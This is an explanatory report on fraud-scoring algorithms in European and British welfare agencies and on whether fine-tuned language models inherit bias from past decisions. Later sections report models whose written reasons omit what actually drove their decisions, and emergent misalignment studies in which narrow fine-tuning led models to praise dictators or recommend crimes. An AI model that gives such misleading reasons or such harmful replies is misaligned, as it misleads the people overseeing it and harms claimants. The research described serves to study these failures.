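To correct the bias, Amsterdam changed how much each training example counted. In a simplified example, 40 of 100 past files from Western applicants are investigation-worthy, compared with 60 of 100 from non-Western applicants. If each investigation-worthy Western file counts as 1.25 files and each investigation-worthy non-Western file as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of 50. The remaining files get the opposite weights, 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western ones. This makes an input less useful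 to the model if it predicts the label only because it is more common in one group.

The method worked in the test on old applications, where Western and non-Western applicants ended up with almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did an existing bias against full-time parents, which the city had not tried to correct.

Amsterdam then used the reweighted model on all incoming applications for about three months in mid-2023. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, although the project was meant to reduce it, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem application hardly changed. The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

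The extra investigations probably happened because the model had learned from files in which suspicion was far more common than in real life, so its threshold was too low. The city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting adjusts a model to the pattern of errors in one set of past files, and new applicants may not have followed that pattern. The pilot also lasted only three months, which left little data for each group. The city couldn't compare the model's results with those of the old process over the same period, because the model had completely replaced it.

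Outsiders know all this because Amsterdam was unusually open. The city ran tests designed by Lighthouse Reports and shared the totals, though it could not exactly reproduce its own earlier results. Its register entry for the model, last edited in September 2025, still lists two advantages: the model picks applications better than staff do, and it treats most groups more equally. The pilot did not support the first claim and left the second in doubt.

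### France, Sweden and Denmark

Several national systems operate on a much larger scale than the Dutch cities' models. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores recipients to decide whom to check, and it confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to select for investigation parents who had claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported in 2024 that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners more often than others. The agency suspended the model in 2025 after the data protection authority intervened.

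Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes up to 60 models in use at Denmark's benefits agency. One estimates whether people who claim to be single really live alone, and another looks for ties to foreign countries. The agency disputed Amnesty's conclusions. A model that looks for unusual living arrangements could wrongly flag families that live with grandparents or apart from a spouse, since they may be following custom rather than hiding a partner.

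### Britain's model for advances

New claimants of Universal Credit can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021–22, DWP, the benefits department, has used a machine-learning model to flag requests that might be fraudulent. It trained the model on historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. A member of staff reviews each flagged request and decides whether to pay.

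DWP avoided one of the Dutch cities' weaknesses by also sending staff a random sample of requests that the model rates as low-risk, and by not telling them which requests the model has flagged. The department can therefore estimate how much fraud the model misses, and reviewers can't defer to the score. On this basis, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model was 2.9 times better at finding fraudulent requests than a random sample.

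The same assessment compares how often the model referred each group's requests and how often staff then refused to pay, which DWP counts as a correct referral. A figure of 1 means the two groups had the same rate.

| Group and comparison | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that the referral was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24, compared with 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65, compared with 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
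| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples, compared with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness, compared with those who didn't | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considers the result good when groups with more referrals also have more correct referrals, since a group with more fraud should have more of both. The model failed that test badly for people aged 55 to 65, whom it referred far more often even though fewer of those referrals were correct. DWP accepted this and promised to retrain the model.

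The test is too lenient, however. DWP considers the result for couples good because both of their numbers are below 1. But when the model referred a couple, staff were only about a quarter as likely to refuse the advance as when it referred a single person. The model probably refers too many couples, even though it refers fewer of them than single people.

The nationality figures show the same conflict between fairness measures as in Amsterdam. Referrals of UK and non-UK nationals were correct about equally often, so the false discovery rates were about the same. But the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so they were also roughly 2.3 times as likely to have a request delayed and then approved. This would be unfair by the measure Amsterdam chose, but not by the false discovery rate. DWP reports that the median delay for an approved request was one day, which is short, though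 people who ask for an advance usually need the money quickly.

The model does not appear to use nationality directly. IMA (2026), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, examined classified information and was assured that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor. As in Amsterdam, the disparity must come from other details. DWP could not test for bias by race, sex or disability because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the design of the data systems had caused this gap in the data.

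### What counts as a fraud investigation?

In October 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. DWP replied that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

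Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claimant is getting the right amount. *Targeted Case Review*, a guide by the advice charity Welfare Benefits Unit, explains that DWP picks claims that might involve overpayment, underpayment or fraud. DWP said staff would make all the decisions.

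Read closely, the first statement is compatible with the second. A review of a claim's accuracy isn't formally a fraud investigation, and a model that sends a request for an advance to a caseworker doesn't refer it "directly" to investigators. But the distinction would mean little to a claimant who has to find months of bank statements because a model selected her claim. The distinction also let the department answer without publishing referral and outcome rates, although it had published such rates for advances the year before.

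Parliament has also been looking at the advances model. In September 2026, the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) recorded the department's assessment of the model's effectiveness.

DWP will need to take care with the new model's labels. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect. DWP had chosen those claims because it thought they might be wrong, so a model trained on them alone would have the selective labels problem. DWP has also committed to £14.6 billion in gross savings from fraud, error and debt work by 2030–31, which could tempt officials to value finding an overpayment more than finding an underpayment.

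### The case for targeting

Agencies need some way to choose whom to investigate. DWP argues that without targeted checks, it would have to either let fraudsters take public money or ask everyone for more evidence. It would need 2.9 times as many random checks as model-selected ones to find 100 fraudulent requests. In Rotterdam, finding 210 breaches would take 1,000 random investigations but about 670 with the model, so even a mediocre model would spare some 330 people an interview.

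Human selection was also biased. Amsterdam's staff wrongly investigated women more often than men before the city had any model, and Rotterdam's theme investigations singled out people for their age, sex and neighbourhood without using an algorithm. A model at least applies one rule to everyone, and someone can test it on 12,000 altered records in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a caseworker.

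A drop in the total number of checks is a weaker argument for targeting when the same people keep getting checked. Random checks are spread evenly across everyone over time, but a model that gives high risk scores to young mothers with poor Dutch will tend to select them year after year. These mothers don't benefit from the drop. Targeting is therefore easier to defend when a check is brief and harmless, like a one-day delay, than when it means a home visit.

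### From tables to text

A language model fine-tuned on the same investigations would still learn from a label that mixes mistakes with fraud, and from files half of which ended in a finding, whereas a random check would produce one in a fifth of cases. Its fairness measures would also conflict, because the formula depends only on who is flagged and who has the label. Leaving out nationality would probably achieve even less than it did in Amsterdam, where fifteen inputs were enough to produce a gap, because a case file contains names, languages, birthplaces and an official's description of the person.

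Other findings depend more on the type of model. Rotterdam's data included few young people, so its decision trees had almost no examples of them to learn from. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about young people before it is fine-tuned on case files. That earlier training could make its predictions about them more reliable, or it could add stereotypes. Rotterdam's model also made crude use of caseworkers' opinions. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have a comment about their attitude on file, and in one profile that Lighthouse Reports tested, the missing comment slightly raised the score. A language model could process the text of the comment itself, and the comment's tone might affect its output.

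Changing one trait at a time is also harder with text. Even with Rotterdam's table, the reporters had to follow more than 130 rules about how inputs depended on one another, so that, for example, nobody with two children was listed as not being a parent. To change a woman into a man in a case file, a tester has to change her name and every pronoun, then decide what to do about her maternity leave and the caseworker's remark that she seemed tearful. If the model drafts a letter instead of giving a score, the tester can't count how many people score above a threshold, and has to compare the decisions in the two letters and how the claimant is treated in each.

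## Do fine-tuned language models inherit the bias of past decisions?

Fine-tuned language models can inherit the bias of past decisions, although most of the evidence comes from outside government. When researchers deliberately added gender bias to training labels, the language models they fine-tuned reproduced it. In an audit based on a homelessness charity's records, fine-tuning made a model far more accurate but widened the gaps between groups. That test covered only about 70 people. No public test appears to compare a language model's bias before and after fine-tuning on asylum or benefit decisions.

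Unlike Rotterdam's decision trees, a language model has tendencies from pretraining, can learn officials' attitudes from their notes, and writes reasons for its decisions.

### Before any casework training

To measure how much bias fine-tuning adds, a tester has to know how the model treated people beforehand. Several teams have prompted ordinary models with invented cases, without any extra training.

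For *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), Huijzer and Chen worked with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security. They used 70 invented requests, including applications for welfare, work visas and mortgages, and varied the person's age, gender and background. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had to answer yes or no, both tended to favour women, younger people and African-Americans. The largest difference was in GPT-4o's answers in Dutch, where the probability of "yes" was 19 percentage points higher for African-Americans than for European-Americans. That figure comes from only ten requests, because the model was nearly certain of its answer to the other 60.

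The same models showed almost no bias when they summarised the requests. When Huijzer and Chen removed the demographic words from each summary and asked the model to decide from the remaining text, the person's background made hardly any difference to the decision. This is mildly reassuring for agencies that want summaries rather than decisions, but the invented requests averaged only 120 words, and a real case file can run to hundreds of pages.

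In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose one from each of 10,000 pairs of invented immigrants, and compared the results with an earlier survey that gave people the same exercise. They estimate that GPT-4 would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 63% of the time, compared with about 53% for the human respondents. Unlike the models, the people also marked down applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia.

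*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports a similar pattern in recruitment, where models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. "Alignment" in that title has the narrower meaning that developers give it.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. The direction of the bias matters more, because it is often the opposite of the bias in welfare agencies' records. Suppose a model approves women's claims 6 percentage points more often than identical claims from men, and an agency's officials approved them 6 points less often. Fine-tuning that moved the model halfway towards the officials would leave no gap. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned model would conclude that it had inherited no bias from the officials, but a little more of the same training would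 produce a bias against women.

### Housing for 471 homeless people

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) compared a language model before and after fine-tuning on real case records. The records came from a charity whose outreach workers saw 471 people at least once a month from 2019 to 2021. The label was the best housing each person reached by 2021: still on the street, a temporary place such as a hospital, a shelter or transitional housing, or permanent supportive housing.

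The researchers turned each person's details into text, including race, gender, age range and earlier housing. In some versions they added a language model's summary of the outreach workers' notes. For each kind of housing, they compared the overall true positive rate with the rates for each racial group, for men and for women. The "largest gap" below is the largest of those differences. The random forest is an older method that combines many decision trees.

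| Model | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, prompted only | 0.232 | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 0.702 | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Fine-tuned, with note summaries | 0.686 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Fine-tuned, with summaries and a cue about past housing | 0.686 | 0.060 | 0.470 |
| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.071 | 0.174 |

Fine-tuning tripled the accuracy and nearly doubled the largest gap between groups. However, the prompted model was a poor baseline for judging fairness, because it did slightly worse than random guessing, which would be right about 25% of the time with four possible outcomes. A model can easily treat groups alike without being accurate. If it predicted "shelter" for everybody, it would have a gap of zero for every outcome, and the prompted models leaned towards that answer. Some of the inequality may have appeared only because the fine-tuned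 model had become accurate enough to do better for some people than for others.

The note summaries cut the largest gap by more than half, from 0.209 to 0.097, with almost no loss of accuracy. This would be an important result if it were reliable, but it could be due to the model's predictions for just one or two people. The test set was 15% of 471 people, or about 71. The charity saw roughly four men for every woman, so perhaps 14 of the 71 were women, spread over four outcomes. If five of those women had reached a shelter, a single extra mistake would lower the model's true positive rate for them by 20 percentage points.

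The cue about past housing points to the same problem. Lee and colleagues told the model that the best housing a person had reached before 2019 was the most useful fact for predicting the outcome. With the note summaries, this raised the largest gap to 0.470. Without them, it lowered the gap from 0.209 to 0.157. They suggest that the cue reinforces historical bias, since past placements reflect unequal access to housing. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the cue widened the gap so much with the summaries and narrowed it without them.

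In the audit, the fine-tuned model was worse at recognising women's outcomes than men's, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the shortage of women in the training data. This doesn't show that the model inherited a caseworker's prejudice. The label recorded where people ended up living rather than an official's decision, and where people live also depends on vacancies, landlords and what they want. The notes were short and heavily redacted, so they probably contained much less of the writer's attitude than a welfare investigator's report would.

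### Adding the bias on purpose

Nobody knows exactly how biased most real records are, so researchers sometimes take a set of labels, treat them as correct and add a known amount of bias.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, did this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which staff had scored on a scale of 4 to 20. They raised men's scores by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same amount. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict the altered scores from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. To measure the result, they rewrote each application to present the applicant as a man or as a woman and compared the two predictions. The expected difference is

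$$\text{bias} = B_0 + 2b \times \Delta$$

where B₀ is the difference when the model trains on the original scores, and Δ is how much the rewriting changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. Isley and colleagues measured Δ as 0.912, so the embeddings carried a very strong signal of gender. B₀ was −0.67, a small advantage for women. If b is 1 point, the same application scores about 1.15 points higher when it appears to come from a man (−0.67 + 2 × 0.912). When b was 2.5 and the model admitted the top fifth of applicants, it admitted almost no women.

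By this formula, predictions inherit bias from the labels only to the extent that the text reveals who someone is. Removing names and pronouns does not fully hide this. After Isley and colleagues made the applications gender-neutral, a model given one application from a man and one from a woman could still pick out the man's about 81% of the time. A case file would probably reveal at least as much.

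Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, ran a similar experiment on fine-tuned language models. The models had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers changed a growing share of the training preferences to favour the stereotypical job. They used those preferences to train a reward model, which scores answers, then fine-tuned the language models on the highest-scoring answers. The more preferences they changed, the more often the fine-tuned models recommended stereotypical jobs. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training.

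This is the clearest evidence that fine-tuned language models inherit bias from labels, but the size of the effect in casework is still unknown. The researchers added one consistent bias to a simple choice, whereas officials' prejudices vary between offices and often affect only borderline cases.

### Models trained on judgments

Courts publish many of their decisions, so researchers have fine-tuned more models on judgments than on benefit files. Most of this work measures how accurately a model predicts the court's rulings, not whether the model treats people fairly.

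*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned small language models on judgments from several legal systems and compared the models' accuracy between groups. The scores below are F1 scores averaged across the possible outcomes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Court and prediction | Groups | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, which rights a state violated | Central and eastern European states; other states | 70.2; 48.7 |
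| European Court of Human Rights, which rights a state violated | Female applicants; male applicants | 60.6; 54.4 |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whether a request succeeds | German; French; Italian | 68.2; 70.6; 65.2 |
| Chinese criminal courts, length of sentence | Female defendants; male defendants | 60.1; 60.3 |

These results complicate the explanation that Lee and colleagues give for their homelessness audit, because a shortage of examples evidently doesn't always harm the smaller group. Women brought only about a quarter of the European cases in which the researchers could identify the applicant's gender, yet the model was more accurate for them. In the Chinese training data, women were 8% of the defendants, and the model was about equally accurate for both sexes.

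A model can also be equally accurate for every group and still be severely biased. If Chinese courts gave women longer sentences than men for the same crime, a model that reproduced every sentence would have no accuracy gap between men and women. A tester could detect this inherited bias by changing only the defendant's gender, as the reporters did with Rotterdam's records.

Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, looked at outcomes instead of accuracy. They trained a decision tree to predict bail from Hindi court documents and found a demographic parity disparity of 0.237 between features associated with Hindus and Muslims. However, a decision tree is not a language model, and demographic parity compares overall rates without adjusting for differences between cases.

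Newer language models have had less scrutiny of this kind. Kmainasi (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?*, fine-tuned two small Llama models on Saudi commercial judgments and found that they performed about as well as larger models. The evaluation covered how closely the output matched real judgments and qualities such as coherence and clarity, so a model could do well on every measure while favouring one kind of litigant.

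Judgments also reflect the habits of individual judges. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. A language model extracted the facts of each case, and conventional models then used them to predict the ruling. The best model trained on a single judge's rulings reached an F1 of 92.85%, while a general model with 20 to 100 times as many examples reached 82.63%. The single-judge models did not predict other judges' rulings well. The mother won in 67% of rulings, so part of the advantage may come from judges who nearly always chose her and were therefore easy to predict. Even so, the result supports the concern that a model trained on named judges' asylum decisions could learn each judge's leanings.

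*Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) reviews research in which asylum applicants in the US were more likely to win if they had a lawyer, had dependants, came from a less free country or had a female judge. Conditions in the applicant's country are legally relevant, and a lawyer may find better evidence, but the judge's gender should make no difference. All of these factors would help a model predict past decisions, whether or not they are proper reasons for granting asylum.

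### When training narrows the gaps

Fine-tuning can also reduce bias when someone chooses the training examples for that purpose. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) fine-tuned three small models to resist bias, and all three did better on its tests in all seven categories, with the largest gains for age, profession and ability. Administrative records differ from such examples because agencies rarely kept them to correct bias.

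Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also make a model's accuracy more even across groups. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on people's answers in past experiments. The model's predictions became more accurate on average across demographic categories, and the difference between the best- and worst-predicted groups shrank by 10.6%. However, the participants described their own views and choices, so the data contained no decisions by officials who might have treated them unfairly.

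Gaebler and colleagues got a stronger result by restricting the reward model to scores on a list of specific criteria, such as accuracy and unequal treatment, rather than letting it learn any pattern in the biased preferences. The scores could show that an answer depended on someone's gender but not which gender it favoured. As the researchers added more bias to the preferences, the fine-tuned models' recommendations hardly changed. Isley and colleagues likewise removed nearly all the measured bias from their admissions model by replacing embeddings with 396 criteria, such as grades and work experience.

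Whether fine-tuning widens or narrows a gap therefore seems to depend on how the training labels compare with the model's existing tendencies. If an agency's officials decided consistently and fairly, fine-tuning could make the model less biased. But an agency can't assume that they did, and if its labels are biased, higher accuracy on past decisions may just mean that the model has learned the bias better.

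### Reasons that leave out the cause

A model's written reasons can leave out what determined its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven prompted models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The researchers made two versions of each application that differed in one detail, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's written reasoning cited that detail. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Where the decision changed, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair with identical finances, the model rejected one applicant and approved the other. The stated reason for the rejection was the debt-to-income ratio, and the stated reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

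The researchers also found biases involving applicants' English proficiency and the formality of their writing. These would be especially worrying in a benefits agency, because many claimants write in a second language or have never written a formal letter.

Mao and Zhao's immigration study found a similar mismatch. GPT-3.5 stated in an interview that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but its choices favoured women. In interviews, the models also suggested extra security checks for people from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia, although their choices showed no bias against those nationalities. An auditor who relied on the interviews would have missed one bias and reported another that did not affect the decisions. This makes it somewhat less reassuring that the models in Lee and colleagues' homelessness audit never mentioned race or gender when asked to justify a prediction.

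Fine-tuning on decision letters could make the problem worse. In the label "Refused: savings over limit", the decision comes before the reason. A model that writes in this order can't change the decision when it generates the reason, so it only produces words that usually follow a refusal. Putting the reasons first would help only if the model's decision then depended on them. In Shenzhen's court system, the outcome comes first by design.

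Officials' own reasons are often poor training examples as well. *ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) collects 12,375 US appeal decisions on employment-based immigration petitions, with nearly 9,000 quotations in which the appeals office criticised the original officer. The office dismissed or rejected 83.8% of the appeals but disagreed with the officer at least partly in 41.5%, so in at least a quarter of all cases it found fault with the officer's findings and still turned down the appeal. If a team used every refusal upheld on appeal as training data, the outcomes would be right but the officers' reasons would often be wrong.

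### Would refusal letters teach suspicion?

Two caseworkers might describe the same interview differently. One writes, "She says her husband moved out in March." The other writes, "She claims her husband has left but could not explain the men's shoes in the hall." If most of an agency's refusals read like the second note, a model fine-tuned on them might treat claimants as unreliable even when their files give no reason for doubt.

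The training method makes it plausible that fine-tuned models inherit the bias of past decisions. The loss adds up over every token in the answer, and in a 400-token refusal letter the decision itself may take only two or three. Most of the rest is explanation and tone. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) offers some indirect support, tracing the biases of several models fine-tuned on books mainly to the books rather than to the models' design. The starting model still mattered, since fine-tuning reduced Llama's references to Islam and Christianity but increased Gemini's.

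None of these studies trained a model on refusal letters to see whether it became more sceptical. A useful experiment would have to separate tone from the number of refusals, because a model that trains only on refusals will learn to refuse whatever their tone. Researchers could take 10,000 past files with a fixed mix of awards and refusals and fine-tune copies of the same model on different versions of the letters:

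| Copy | Decisions in the letters | Wording of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| A | As the officials made them | Original |
| B | As the officials made them | Rewritten neutrally, with the same facts and reasons |
| C | Corrected by independent reviewers | Neutral |

The researchers would test all three copies, and the model before fine-tuning, on new files that the reviewers had also decided. If copy A refused more valid claims than copy B, the tone of the letters would be responsible. A difference between B and C would come from the officials' mistakes and biases. People who did not know which copy had written a letter could rate how much doubt it expressed about the claimant's word, and the researchers could count how often each copy asked for more documents. They would also need to train each copy several times, since chance affects every training run.

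To test for inherited bias, the researchers would change one detail in each file, such as the claimant's name or nationality, and compare the decisions. To test whether the stated reason determined the decision, they would change the fact cited in the letter. Suppose a copy refuses the single parent with £17,200 because her savings exceed the £16,000 limit. They lower her savings to £12,000 and run the file again. If the model still refuses, now citing a missing bank statement, and nothing in the file justifies a refusal, her savings probably did not determine the first decision.

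The test would need far more people than the homelessness audit had. If about half of claims are refused, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in refusal rates between two separate groups requires roughly 1,600 files in each group. Comparing two versions of the same file usually takes fewer. Afsharrad's collection could supply examples of officers' errors, but it contains the appeals office's decisions, not the officers' original letters. Only an agency could provide those letters and the files behind them.

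## Can training on case records change a model's behaviour outside casework?

It might, but nobody appears to have tested this on government records. Researchers have repeatedly fine-tuned language models on one narrow kind of bad answer and found that the models then gave harmful replies on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. A study from November 2026 found the same effect with answers that were false but otherwise harmless. Files from wrongly decided cases could plausibly have this effect too. However, language models wrote nearly all the training text in these experiments, and when one team tried text written by people, it did not reliably cause emergent misalignment.

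### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley's team had selected, compared with 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

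In these experiments, "misaligned" has a narrower meaning than in casework. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish doesn't count.

When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The effect seemed to depend on what the code implied about its writer's intentions, since the code alone couldn't explain the difference.

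In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the main experiment on four models, with secure code as a control. The figures are average alignment scores, so higher is better.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
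| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, found it after training on incorrect advice about law, health, personal finance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This matters for casework because bad decisions usually look much like good ones.

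The result with the security course is less certain. When Nadaf repeated it on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the teaching version led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. A more sensitive measurement did support the original finding. At the first step of training, the insecure version pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the teaching version did, and the difference was about 7% of the push the two had in common.

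### A character already in the model

A popular explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate. A model trained to predict text has to predict what many kinds of people would write. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that later training settles which of those characters the assistant resembles. On this account, training on an answer makes the assistant more like someone who would give that answer. For example, someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training the assistant to do the same would make it more malicious in general.

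Suppose a model trains on many letters that read "Refused: savings over limit", although the bank statement in each file shows savings well below the limit. The writer might be hostile to claimants, careless or under pressure to refuse. If the account is right, the model could become more like any of these people. The usual test questions check for things like praise of dictators, so they might miss the change if the model has become more like a careless official.

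Nadaf looked for such a character inside the Qwen model before any harmful training. The model processed the same response twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in its internal activity came from the description of the speaker. The difference formed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked this pattern throughout harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. However, these results come from one model, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

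*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features. One feature in Google's Gemma 3 responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Strengthening it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect.

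Costa and Vicente think fine-tuning may also degrade the whole range of characters a model can play. They had each model answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Their measure of how stable a model's answers were when a question was repeated fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. Much of the instability therefore came from fine-tuning itself. An agency that trained a model only on sound decisions might still want to check whether it treats identical claims alike.

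### Objections to the character account

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to test questions that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representations. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew. Models that the researchers simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The paper rejects the idea of a general evil character.

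The two explanations may be compatible, since a learned character could be active mainly on questions that resemble the training data. Given the distance finding, the effects of any misalignment caused by an agency's case files would probably be worst in related work, such as advising a claimant about an appeal, and much weaker in unrelated work, such as translating a press release.

Other researchers doubt how robust the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little training on good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when they controlled for response length. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological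 ones. About 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned, comparable to the 4.0% that another team had found with insecure code. If unusual tastes can produce as much misalignment as insecure code, a rate of a few per cent is weak evidence that the training data was morally bad.

### Training a model against what it knows

Most of these experiments used advice or code that could hurt someone. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether false answers with no harmful content would have the same effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

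The researchers had the model write a wrong answer to each question, then rewrite it up to three times to make it worse. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. In one trivia example, a mildly wrong answer places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each level, and another on correct answers.

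Models trained on the mildest errors in mathematics gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 4% of the time, compared with over 60% for models trained on the worst errors. The models lost little of their general ability, so the misaligned replies were not just a sign of general damage from the training. The pattern held in the other three subjects and in two other models.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute this to the model's beliefs. "Belief" here refers to a measurement and implies nothing about consciousness. One measure is the probability the model gives to an answer in a multiple-choice question. The other is the score from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate how strongly the model represents a statement as true. The less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8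 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. After training, the model wrote wrong answers in free responses but still gave higher probability to the right ones in multiple-choice questions.

### One false fact at a time

Developers rarely train a model on thousands of absurd answers, so the team also tried changing a single fact. They chose 12 facts that the model already believed, such as the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and trained it to state the opposite. For each fact they calculated the belief in the truth that survived training:

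$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

The first two terms are the probe's average scores for statements of the true version and the false version, and σ is the standard deviation of its scores on unrelated text. If the true statements average 2.0, the false ones average 0.5, and σ is 1.5, the surviving belief is 1. A negative result means the false version has displaced the true one.

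All the fine-tuned models stated the false fact, but those that retained more belief in the truth gave more misaligned replies elsewhere. The correlation was 0.96 on the first set of test questions and 0.77 on the second. Pluto showed more misalignment than its remaining belief would predict.

The researchers then compared two ways of teaching the same falsehood. In the first, they generated the training answers by instructing a model to assert that Remain had won the referendum and never admit this was false. In the second, they described a world in which Remain had won, including what followed from it, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the new model saw only questions and answers. The second method caused less misalignment than the first for 11 of the 12 facts, and most of the models trained with it treated the falsehood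 as true.

None of the team's checks on the training text gave a useful warning. A safety filter flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any of the false datasets, and a language model judge flagged at most 1.25%, although both flagged more than 75% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. The team also measured how far each dataset pushed the model towards traits such as dishonesty and manipulativeness. Both false versions scored about the same, and higher than the true one, so the measurement detected the falsehood but didn't predict how much harm it would do.

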